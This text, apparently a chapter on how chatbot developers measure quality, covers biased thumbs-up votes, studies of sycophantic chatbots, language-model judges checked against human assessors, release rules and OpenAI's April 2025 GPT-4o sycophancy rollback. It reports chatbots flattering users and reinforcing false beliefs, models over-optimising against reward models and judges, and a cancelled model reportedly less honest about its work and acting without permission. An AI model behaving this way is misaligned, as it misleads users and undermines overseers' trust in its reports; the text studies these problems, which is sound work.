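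Users who keep returning aren't necessarily benefiting, either. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less with other people. The researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. Either way, a developer who measured success by daily use would have given some of the loneliest participants the highest scores.

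### Why 90% satisfaction can look like 60%

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come only from users who choose to vote, and dissatisfied users may have more reason to. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations and satisfies the user in 90% of them. Satisfied users give a thumbs-up 0.5% of the time and otherwise don't vote, while dissatisfied users give a thumbs-down 3% of the time and otherwise don't vote. The chatbot would receive 450 thumbs-up and 300 thumbs-down, so only 60% of its ratings would be positive.

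| | Conversations | Share that get a vote | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 90,000 | 0.5% | 450 up |
| Dissatisfied | 10,000 | 3% | 300 down |
| Total | 100,000 | 0.75% | 750 |

Only 450 of the 750 votes, or 60%, are positive. In general, if *s* is the share of satisfied users, *a* is how often they vote and *b* is how often dissatisfied users vote, then

positive share = *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

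As with errors that raters share, collecting more votes would only make the team surer of the wrong figure.

Changes in the positive share over time can also mislead. If a redesign makes the thumbs-up button easier to see and satisfied users start voting 1% of the time, the positive share rises to 75% even though the answers are the same. If voting rates stay at their original levels and better answers raise satisfaction from 90% to 92%, the positive share rises by nearly six points, to about 66%, although satisfaction rose by only two points.

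An A/B test avoids this problem only if the new version doesn't affect who votes. A friendlier chatbot could get more of its satisfied users to click thumbs-up, much as Meta's chatbot got more hearts by saying goodbye. The team should therefore report the number of thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes per conversation separately, along with the share of votes that are positive.

To estimate satisfaction directly, the team can ask a random sample of users. Some won't answer, but the team knows how many it asked. Suppose it asks 1,000 people, 600 reply and 540 of those are satisfied. The true figure for the sample is then between 54%, if everyone who didn't reply was dissatisfied, and 94%, if they were all satisfied. The team could narrow this range by sending reminders and checking whether late repliers are less satisfied. The same calculation for 750 votes in 100,000 conversations would give a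 range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

### When people like advice that harms them

Even a perfect survey would measure only satisfaction. Raters prefer agreement, and users may like a sycophantic answer even more than raters do because it supports their own side.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either tended to take their side or didn't. Those who got the sycophantic version became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

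The sycophantic chatbot would therefore have scored higher on each of the usual measures of satisfaction. The experiments measured people's intentions, not their actions, so they don't show that any friendship ended. Some participants may also have been right not to apologise. But if a chatbot takes people's side whatever the facts, their greater certainty is not evidence that its advice was good.

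*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports a similar finding for political conversations. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with agreeable chatbots made participants' views more extreme and made them more certain of those views. Participants preferred these chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered chatbots that challenged them highly biased. If users had been asked to rate the chatbots' fairness, they would therefore have given higher ratings to the ones that presented only the user's side.

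Ordinary feedback shows the same pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated labels to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort someone's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values, such as the chatbot confirming that a user is being persecuted. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users rated conversations more positively when the potential for such harm was greater.

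Users tended to give worse ratings when they appeared to have acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it, but those who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably. The evidence about what happened to users is limited, because researchers could see only what they mentioned in the chat, and only for the few who voted. Still, it suggests that a later rating can reveal bad advice once its consequences are obvious, but not a mistaken belief that the user still holds.

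### Measuring what happened afterwards

A team should therefore ask users what happened after a conversation as well as how satisfied they were. A week after a conversation about a quarrel, it could ask whether the user spoke to the other person, how that went and whether the user would make the same choice again. If the user agrees, the team could also ask the other person a few questions. For factual advice, the team could test what people believe and how confident they are before the conversation, just after it and a week later. The chatbot has failed if people become more confident but no more accurate, even if they liked it.

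The team needs a comparison group, because many quarrels end and many people recover from back pain without a chatbot's help. It can randomly assign volunteers to two versions of the chatbot and later ask both groups the same questions. It must not give real patients advice it believes is unsafe, but it could compare two replies that both tell people on warfarin to ask a pharmacist before taking ibuprofen, one in a single clear sentence and the other at the end of a long, friendly explanation.

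Serious harm is usually too rare to measure by asking users follow-up questions. If one reply about a medicine led to bleeding in 1% of users and another in 0.5%, a team would need answers from about 4,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could instead count how many people spoke to a pharmacist before taking the medicine. If 50% did so after one reply and 40% after the other, about 390 people in each group would be enough.

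## Grading with language models and checking them against people

Following up with hundreds of users takes weeks, and a team may build several new versions of its chatbot in that time. Automated tests can score each version within hours. An ordinary program can check the answers in some of these tests, but others need a language model to grade them.

A program can check whether the answer to a sum is 408, or whether the chatbot's code passes a set of tests. It applies the same rule every time, whichever model wrote the answer. But few such rules work for ordinary prose. A program that searches for "talk to your doctor" would fail a reply that sends the woman on warfarin to a pharmacist, and pass one that says "there is no need to talk to your doctor".

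A model judge can usually tell these replies apart, and its task is easier if a person has already written the right answer. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026) describes a test of which language models could answer which questions. The organisers had planned for NIST's assessors to label the models' answers. Instead, people at NIST supplied correct answers to 37 of the 50 questions, and GPT-5 graded each model's answer 0, 1 or 2 by comparing it with NIST's answer.

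Most requests to a chatbot have no agreed answer, so a model grading the replies also has to determine what a good reply would contain. A team needs evidence that people would give the same grades.

### How Bing tested its model judge

Bing has used language models alongside expert human labellers for most of its offline measurements since late 2022. To choose a model and a prompt, Thomas and colleagues compared the models' labels with gold labels from people rating their own searches. Most of these searchers were Microsoft employees and contractors doing their normal work, and some were members of the public. They marked results as good, neutral or bad at or near the time of the search, while viewing the whole results page. A labeller was counted as right about a pair of results if it scored the searcher's preferred result higher.

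The table compares each group with typical crowd workers.

| Labeller | Accuracy | Waiting time | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing employees | +24% | Hours to days | 1/100 | 8 times |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | Hours to days | 1/15 | 5 times |
| Typical crowd workers | Baseline | Hours | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | Minutes to hours | 10 times | 1/20 |

The employees were mainly scientists and engineers who worked on Bing's quality measures. GPT-4 still matched the searchers slightly more often than they did, at 1/160 of the cost. GPT-4's figure comes from the best prompt Bing found, so luck in choosing that prompt may explain part of its small lead over the employees, but is unlikely to explain its much larger lead over typical crowd workers. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that judging web pages may be an easy task for a model that learned from web text.

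Thomas and colleagues tested how the prompt affected GPT-4's labels on a public TREC collection from 2004, where the assessors had written the search topics themselves. GPT-4 labelled 3,000 documents with each of 32 prompts, which differed in which of five features they included. They measured how much each feature changed the agreement between GPT-4 and the assessors, using kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

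| Feature of the prompt | Average change in kappa |
|---|---|
| Asks for separate scores for topic and trustworthiness before the overall score | +0.21 |
| Explains which documents should count as relevant | +0.06 |
| Describes the query more fully | +0.01 |
| Tells the model that it is a search quality rater | −0.04 |
| Asks the model to simulate five raters | −0.13 |

Thomas and colleagues thought that separate scores probably helped because they made the model work in steps, and that the choice of topic and trustworthiness as the qualities to score mattered less. This is another reason to split a rating form into separate questions, even when only a model will fill it in.

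They then took the prompt with the highest kappa, 0.64, and reworded its instructions in 42 ways without changing the task. Kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. One of the better versions used shorter sentences and called the three grades "no match", "some match" and "great match". It wasn't obvious from the wordings which would do well.

A published figure for a model judge applies to one wording of one prompt. A team should try many wordings against its own gold labels, then test the best one on labels it held back. Thomas and colleagues split their documents into random halves 1,000 times, each time picking the wording that did best on the first half. That wording beat the original on the second half 989 times. If the team changes the wording between two releases, it has to regrade the old release's answers with the new wording before comparing scores.

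### The dispute over replacing assessors

Bing's system was private, so Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) released *UMBRELA*, an open version that used GPT-4o. On five years of TREC data, with grades reduced to relevant or irrelevant, kappa between UMBRELA and the human assessors was 0.42 to 0.50. Yet UMBRELA ranked the competing search systems in nearly the same order as the assessors did, with a Kendall's τ of 0.87 to 0.94. Its disagreements with them about single documents mostly cancelled out in the averages, much as disagreements between people had in Voorhees's experiment.

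GPT-4o might have seen some of those old labels in training, so Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, ran UMBRELA during that year's TREC on new queries from Bing's logs. Nineteen teams submitted 77 entries. The researchers ranked the entries by the quality of their top 20 results, once with UMBRELA's labels and once with the assessors'. On the 27 queries that assessors judged without UMBRELA's help, τ between the two rankings was 0.89. When entries were ranked separately on each query, τ averaged only 0.55. The researchers concluded that UMBRELA could replace assessors for ranking systems in evaluations like TREC. They also tried having people edit UMBRELA's labels, or judge only the passages it had not rejected, but neither brought the ranking closer to the one based only on human labels.

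People were stricter than UMBRELA. Both gave the top grade to 263 passages, but people graded another 384 of UMBRELA's top-grade passages one grade lower. Some disagreements were defensible on both sides. For a query about the Roman general Marius, UMBRELA gave the top grade to a page of clues that described him without naming him, and the assessor marked the page irrelevant. The study had no second group of assessors, so it can't show whether UMBRELA disagreed with people more than people would have disagreed with each other.

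Soboroff, who co-wrote the study, had already argued against replacing people in a 2024 paper, *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. He pointed out that a score measures how well a system matches the answer key, so a system loses points when it is right and the key is wrong. No system can therefore score higher than the key, and if a model wrote the key, a better model will look worse. For example, a judge that doesn't know ibuprofen interacts with warfarin may mark down a new chatbot for what looks like a needless warning and give full marks to an old one that left the warning out.

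Soboroff accepts that human labels also set a limit. But developers often build their systems from the same models they would use as judges, so the system and the answer key may share mistakes. He also asks why anyone who trusted a model to judge relevance would not use it as the search engine. One reason is cost, since a judge grades only a sample while a search engine has to serve everyone. Soboroff considers cost an engineering problem that will probably go away.

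Soboroff's argument is strongest against a fixed answer key that nobody checks. Bing could show that GPT-4 was more accurate than its human labellers because Bing had separate labels from searchers. Soboroff also allows a model to write the key if it has information that the systems being graded lack, such as human judgements on the same topics. NIST's 37 written answers gave GPT-5 that kind of advantage.

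Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, re-examined the TREC results. Among the 20 best systems, τ between UMBRELA and people fell from 0.89 to 0.51, which means that their rankings differed on the order of 24% of pairs. This is a serious weakness because developers care most about the best systems. However, the best systems tend to have similar scores, and two groups of people judging only 27 queries might have disagreed about many of the same pairs.

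The evidence from a system designed to score well with a language-model judge is harder to dismiss. A team from Waterloo, Clarke's university, collected the top results from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them and ranked them by those grades. The entry placed fifth when graded with UMBRELA and 28th when graded by people.

Clarke and Dietz also simulated what would happen if every team did something similar. They used UMBRELA's grades to reorder each system's results, then scored them with UMBRELA and with people's labels.

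| Agreement between UMBRELA and people | Original systems | After reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in a different order, top 60 systems | 8% | 18% |
| τ, top 60 systems | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| τ, top 20 systems | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Twelve of the reordered systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's labels, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with people's labels. The simulation is an extreme case, because the systems ordered their results by the same grades later used to score them. But the reordering also raised the systems' scores with people's labels, so developers have a good reason to build the judge into their product. Once they do, the judge's scores are no longer independent evidence of the product's quality.

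The same circularity can arise with a chatbot. A developer might train it on a judge's scores, or have it write five replies and show the user the one the judge grades highest. In both cases, the developer needs people, or at least an unrelated judge, to check whether the replies have improved.

### What newer judges still get wrong

TREC repeated the comparison in 2025 with longer requests and newer models. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' overall rankings again followed people's closely, but that they disagreed much more on individual requests. Teams could also enter their own automatic judges, which graded documents from 0 to 4. The best judges gave the same grade as the assessors only 30% to 34% of the time.

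One part of the evaluation shows that a judge can rank systems fairly well but give the wrong scores. For 22 requests, assessors and GPT-4.1 used the same list of essential points and separately decided which ones each answer fully covered. GPT-4.1 scored all 20 human-scored systems higher than the assessors did, by about nine percentage points on average. The assessors put one system narrowly ahead of another, 39% to 37%, but GPT-4.1 reversed the order, giving the first 48% and the second 50%. A team with a release threshold of 45% would have passed both systems on GPT-4.1's scores and neither on the assessors' scores.

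GPT-5.4 also graded too generously in *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a small study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies. On a scale from 0 to 2, its average score for correctness was 1.44, compared with 1.24 from people, and agreement between them was low (kappa 0.14). They agreed more on whether answers followed from the retrieved documents, with averages of 1.67 and 1.63 and a kappa of 0.40. That question is narrower, and the judge was given the documents.

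In *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026), a language-model judge gave the same label as TREC's assessors 82% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.47. These studies show that a team can't assume a recent model will apply the same standard as the team's raters, though they don't prove that people were right in every disagreement.

A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) review evidence that models give higher scores to answers from models in their own family, even where people see no real difference. Clarke and Dietz cite an experiment by Balog and colleagues in which model judges clearly favoured search systems that used language models to rank their results.

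A judge may give its own answers high scores because it is biased or because those answers are better. To tell which, the team needs people's verdicts on the same pairs. Suppose model A is the judge and chooses its own answers over model B's 60% of the time. That suggests self-preference if people choose A's answers only 50% of the time, but not if they also choose them 60% of the time.

Dietz and colleagues suggest keeping one family of models for judging only. Another option is to take a majority vote of several models, excluding any related to the system under test. Valence, a workplace AI coaching company, uses different models to write its conversations and to score them, and calibrates the scores against human labels. These precautions help less if the models share much of their training text, as many do.

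### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

A team can also measure its judge's bias on a small sample and subtract it, a method called prediction-powered inference that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023. The judge labels a large set of answers, and people label a small one to reveal the judge's systematic error (*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2026).

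Suppose the judge accepts 82% of 10,000 answers. The team draws a separate random sample of 500 answers, and both the judge and people grade them. The judge accepts 81% of these and people accept 74%, so the judge is 7 points too generous:

corrected estimate = 82% + (74% − 81%) = 75%

Without the correction, the team would have reported 82% with a 95% margin of error of less than one point.

The corrected estimate has two sources of random error, one from each sample:

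standard error = √(*V*ⱼ/*N* + *V*ₔ/*n*)

Here *N* is 10,000 and *n* is 500. *V*ⱼ is the variance of the judge's verdicts, which is 0.82 × 0.18, or 0.148. *V*ₔ is the variance of the difference between the two verdicts on the same answer. Suppose the judge and people differ on 15% of answers, with only the judge accepting 11% and only people accepting 4%. Then *V*ₔ is 0.15 − 0.07², or 0.145, and the standard error is

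√(0.148/10,000 + 0.145/500) ≈ 0.017

or about 1.7 percentage points. The 500 human ratings alone would give an estimate of 74% with a standard error of √(0.74 × 0.26/500), or 2.0 points.

The improvement is small. The team would get the same precision from about 630 human ratings, so the judge's 10,000 extra labels added only as much precision as about 130 more human ratings. Another million judge labels would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining error comes from estimating the judge's bias on just 500 answers.

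At Bing's relative prices, 10,000 labels from GPT-4 cost as much as 500 from typical crowd workers or 100 from the best ones. A team whose crowd workers were accurate enough would have done better to buy another 500 of their labels than the 10,000 from GPT-4. Buying 100 from the best workers would have been about as good value as buying the GPT-4 labels. Prices have since changed, but a team can repeat this calculation with the prices it pays.

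A more accurate judge helps far more. If it differed from people on 5% of answers, accepting 4% that they rejected and rejecting 1% that they accepted, the standard error would fall to about 1.1 points. Human ratings alone would match that only with more than 1,600 ratings. If the judge differed on 25% of answers, the corrected estimate would be less precise than one based on the human ratings alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic's 2024 refinement, PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge's labels less weight when they predict people's labels poorly. In the original example, the best weight is about 0.6, which lowers the standard error from 1.7 to 1.6 points.

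The correction works only if the 500 answers are a random sample of the same kind of answers as the 10,000, and the same judge model and prompt grade both sets. It also can't be more accurate than the human raters. If they overlook a missing warning about warfarin as often as the judge does, the correction for that mistake will be zero. A pharmacist should therefore grade the sample of medical answers.

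The judge's scores need a separate correction for each version of a chatbot. Suppose the judge accepts 82% of the old version's answers and 85% of the new version's. If those rates are 7 points too high for the old version and 12 points too high for the new one, the corrected rates are 75% and 73%. The judge may overrate the new version more because that version has learned to produce answers the judge favors, or because the two may share a model family. With 500 human ratings for each version, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly 5 points. The team still wouldn't know which version was better, but it would know that a 3-point lead in the judge's scores was no reason to release the new one.

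### Sending people the hardest cases

A random sample is best for measuring a judge's bias, but people then spend much of their time on easy answers. *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (Takehi, Sakai, Voorhees and Soboroff, 2025) describes a way to choose harder ones. The system uses a model to estimate how likely each document is to be relevant and sends people the documents with estimates closest to 50%. It then uses their verdicts to correct the model's probabilities. For example, if people accept only 30% of the documents that the model rated 60% likely to be relevant, the system treats a rating of 60% as 30%. It repeats these steps until the money for human labels runs out, and the corrected model labels the rest.

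On four TREC collections, this method ranked search systems more accurately than the alternatives at almost every budget. Soboroff's part in it suggests that he objects to letting a model write the answer key alone, not to using models at all.

Hand-picked hard cases don't reliably show how much disagreement there is on other cases, whether the rater is a person or a model. A team therefore still needs a separate random sample to estimate the model judge's overall bias.

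### Monitoring a judge over time

A judge that passed its first test may not stay accurate. Dietz and colleagues warn that companies can update or withdraw a model without notice. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) recommends testing a judge against people again whenever the model, the subject or the kind of system changes.

Bing's two checks detect different problems. If the judge's labels change on the fixed set of queries, the model or the prompt has changed, since the results have not. An anchor set for human raters works the same way. The fixed set can't show that the judge handles a new kind of answer badly, but the weekly sample, which trained assessors relabel, may. Thomas and colleagues report that large shifts in disagreement were rare, and that specialists agreed with the model as often as with the assessors. A team should therefore investigate a shift before blaming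 the judge.

Some weekly changes in the disagreement rate will be due to chance. If people and the judge normally differ on 15% of answers and the team checks 200 a week, the rate will reach 20% once or twice a year even if nothing changes. When it does, the team could check a few hundred more answers before deciding whether to stop using the judge.

It should also record which way the disagreements go. In the earlier example, the judge was too generous on 11% of answers and too strict on 4%. If those figures were swapped, the disagreement rate would still be 15%, but the judge's average score would fall by 14 points with no change in the chatbot.

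People who check the judge should not see its verdict first. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which assessors who saw a model's answer tended to accept it, even when it was clearly wrong. The 2024 TREC comparison fits this pattern. The average per-query τ between UMBRELA and the assessors was 0.55 when the assessors worked alone and 0.72 when they edited UMBRELA's labels, though the two groups judged different queries. If reviewers must see the verdicts, Dietz and colleagues suggest reversing some at random and rewarding reviewers who catch them. A reviewer who approves most of the reversed verdicts is probably also approving the judge's real mistakes.

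## Combining the signals into a release decision

By the time a new version of a chatbot is ready, a team may have rater scores, thumbs votes, automated tests and a separate test for sycophancy, all in different units. It can put them on one scale by dividing each change by the standard deviation of that signal's changes across past versions. A change of 1.0 is then about as large as a typical change between versions. Suppose the results are:

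| Signal | Standardised change (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Rater scores | +1.2 |
| Thumbs votes | +1.0 |
| Automated tests | 0 |
| Sycophancy test | −1.0 |

### Averages, floors, stages and reviewers

The team could take a weighted average of the changes. With equal weights, the average is (1.2 + 1.0 + 0 − 1.0) / 4, or +0.3, so the team would release this version if it required only an average above zero. The team could instead set a minimum for each signal. With a minimum of −0.5, the −1.0 on sycophancy would block the release regardless of gains elsewhere.

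In an average, a gain on one signal can offset a loss on any other. This is reasonable for tone and length, since users may accept a slightly longer answer if it is friendlier, but not for dangerous advice such as the warfarin reply.

Many teams test in stages. They run cheap automated tests on every version, send the ones that pass to raters, and try only the best few on real users. This saves money and keeps the worst versions away from the public. But if no stage tests for sycophancy, the user trial may simply favor the most flattering of the remaining versions.

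People can also review the results and decide whether to release, as Google's engineers do before a launch. Reviewers can notice a fault that no test covers, but they may persuade themselves to approve a release they want.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on an August update to ChatGPT, describes a majority vote among tests. OpenAI had three tests for whether a model could help experts create new biological threats. The model scored below the threshold on two, so the company skipped the third, which could not change the result. A majority vote makes sense when several tests measure the same ability. It would be a bad rule for the four signals above because they measure different things, and a majority of good results would hide a serious problem that only one signal detected.

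### How to justify the weights

Weighting the four signals equally is still a choice. If the other three signals split the remaining weight equally, the average in the example falls below zero only when the sycophancy test gets more than 42% of the total weight.

The weights also depend on how the team counts its signals. Raters and users may have rewarded the same flattery, in which case the team has counted it twice. If it combines the rater and user signals into one with a change of +1.1, the equal-weight average falls from +0.3 across four signals to about +0.03 across three.

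A better way to choose weights is to check how well each signal predicted something that matters, such as whether users later reported that the chatbot had solved their problem. Suppose a regression on past versions gives weights of 0.4 for ratings, 0.1 for thumbs, 0.3 for automated tests and 0.8 for sycophancy. The predicted change in that outcome is

0.4 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.8 × 1.0 = −0.22

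and the team should not release the version.

Few teams have enough releases to estimate such weights well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. A formula with four weights and a constant can usually fit any five releases exactly, even if the signals are meaningless. A team can get more data by tracking users after every A/B test, including tests of versions it rejected. The team also needs to measure an outcome other than daily use, or the formula will give the most weight to whatever keeps people chatting.

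OpenAI has justified some smaller choices with data. Long answers tend to score higher on its health tests, so it ran several models at different response lengths and estimated how many points the extra text added. On the test for clinical use, it now subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) recommends that test over older versions because gains on it were better predictors of gains on other tests that the company kept separate. This is a good reason to prefer it, though predicting results on other tests is easier than predicting whether patients get better.

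### The cost of too many floors

Every floor will sometimes block a good version by chance. If each standardised change has a standard error of 0.4, a version with no real decline would fall below a floor of −0.5 about 11% of the time. With 20 independent tests like this, it would fail at least one 89% of the time.

The team can reduce these false alarms in two ways. It can test four times as many requests, which halves the standard error and lowers the chance of a false alarm from 89% to about 12%. Or it can repeat each failed test on new requests and block the release only if the version fails again. Repeating failed tests requires less testing and lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 20%. However, a version with a real decline of 1.0 on one test may pass the repeat test, so the team's chance of catching it falls from 89% to 80%.

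Too many false alarms can also teach people to explain failures away. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that one of the company's new models handled five categories of forbidden content worse than GPT-4o did. OpenAI attributed three of the declines to chance. The other two, in threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, were statistically significant. Researchers read the sexual content and judged the violations to be of low severity, and OpenAI noted that another of its models had a similar score for hate speech. It released the new model and promised improvements in both categories.

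These may have been sensible decisions. But a team can find an excuse for almost any failure, so it should write down in advance which failures block a release and what evidence would overturn a block. It can keep fixed floors for a few serious harms and send smaller declines to reviewers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had far more than four signals when it updated GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a reward signal in training.

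*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company chose the final version. The *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the article. Engineers made many candidates, kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and tried these on some users in A/B tests. The clear winner was a version known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day.

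OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each new model, which they informally called a "vibe check". Some of them reported that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because it had done well on almost everything they had measured.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The company later acknowledged more serious faults, including fuelling anger, encouraging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. By Sunday it had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

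OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account on 2 May, it described the release process in detail but was more cautious about the cause.

| Claim | How firmly OpenAI stated it |
|---|---|
| The update added thumbs votes as a reward signal | As fact |
| Offline tests and A/B tests generally looked good | As fact |
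| No release test tracked sycophancy | As fact |
| Each of the combined changes may have contributed | As an "early assessment" |
| Together, they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy | As its belief |
| Thumbs votes amplified the problem | As likely |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | As something seen in some cases, without evidence of a broad effect |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported a firmer conclusion, that teams inside OpenAI had traced the problem to giving too much weight to conversations users liked. That fits what happened when Meta trained its chatbot on hearts. But neither account includes the most direct test, retraining the same model without the thumbs signal and measuring how much of the sycophancy disappears.

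The accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite three employees who recalled that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. If the employees are right, the decision-makers had a more specific warning than OpenAI's account suggests.

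### What a better rule would have caught

Averaging OpenAI's signals would have favoured release. Requiring a minimum score on each signal would have too, because the company had no release test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, already prohibited it. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, while tests for invented facts and deception were mostly used to track progress.

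Lambert (2025) argued in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that OpenAI had made its training more complex faster than it had improved its tests, and estimated that a company like OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release. Many good results can make a team overconfident if none of the checks would reveal a fault.

The testers' impressions were therefore the only evidence against the release. Testers may also have doubts about versions that turn out well, so a vague doubt shouldn't always stop a release. To learn how reliable these doubts are, a team can have testers record predictions before they see the A/B results, then compare the predictions with what happens after launch. Over time, it can weight the testers' judgement by that record, as it would any other signal.

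A team that compares each version only with the previous one can accept a bad starting point or a slow decline. GG, the version OpenAI restored in the rollback, had also been sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, but OpenAI did not want to lose its improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Ten releases that each lose 0.4 on the sycophancy test would all pass a floor of −0.5 but lose 4.0 in total. The team therefore also needs a fixed limit, such as a maximum share of answers that endorse a user's false belief.

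### What OpenAI changed

In its May account, OpenAI promised six changes:

- to treat problems of behaviour, such as deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only indirect or comes from testers' impressions
- to consider an early trial for users who volunteer to give feedback
- to give hands-on testing more weight
- to improve its offline tests and A/B tests
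- to test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
- to tell users about small updates and known limitations.

OpenAI has since added several of the missing tests. In October 2025, for example, it created one for emotional reliance on the chatbot, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The August 2026 report on GPT-5.6 also gives results for emotional reliance, but its contents list no separate test for sycophancy, so readers can't tell from it whether the update made ChatGPT more or less sycophantic.

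There is better evidence that OpenAI now blocks some releases because of behaviour. In September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had become less lazy, but also less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission. The improvement did not make up for the declines, which is consistent with a floor, though reviewers could have reached the same decision without one.

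### Why a score becomes less reliable once a team trains on it

To reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, OpenAI graded replies for it and used the grades as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. This is weak evidence of improvement on its own, because the company had trained on the same kind of score. A random sample of replies from early A/B tests is stronger evidence, with sycophancy 69% lower among free users and 75% lower among paying users. But if the same grader labelled both sets, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid what that grader detects.

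Goodhart's law is the warning that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens in language models. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true one. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, and then optimised a chatbot to score highly on one of the smaller models.

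At first, both scores rose. As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept rising while the true score levelled off and then fell. In one method, the chatbot wrote *n* answers and the small reward model picked the best. The true score followed the formula

true score = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the chatbot's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. More precisely, *d* is the square root of a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which here equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

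Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Picking the best of about 150 answers gives a *d* of 2 and a true score of 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.0, which is the highest possible. Picking the best of about 22,000 takes far more compute but gives a *d* of 3 and a true score of only 0.75.

Some of the gap between the two scores comes from luck. If true quality and random error vary equally, answers that score 2 points above average will have a mean true quality only 1 point above average. But with ordinary random errors, higher-scoring answers would still be better on average, so these errors don't explain why the true score falls. One possible cause is a type of answer that the reward model consistently overrates. The more a developer optimises, the more of those answers the chatbot will produce. Meta's extra goodbyes are a likely example.

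### More ratings help only slowly

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave better results and less over-optimisation. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how quickly the benefit grows. With *M* comparisons and a limit *K* on how far training may move the chatbot from its starting point, the best possible gain is roughly proportional to

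√min(ln *M*, *K*)

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If *K* is much larger than ln *M*, the developer is optimising further than its data can support. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted their results closely, though they too used a large reward model in place of people.

Because of the logarithm, going from 100,000 comparisons to 200,000 raises the possible gain by only about 3%. A team that sees signs of over-optimisation will therefore usually do better to stop training earlier or find a different kind of evidence than to double its budget for the same ratings.

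Over-optimisation also occurs when developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality and found scaling laws of much the same shape as those for reward models. Correcting the training for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

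### What a chatbot can learn from thumbs votes

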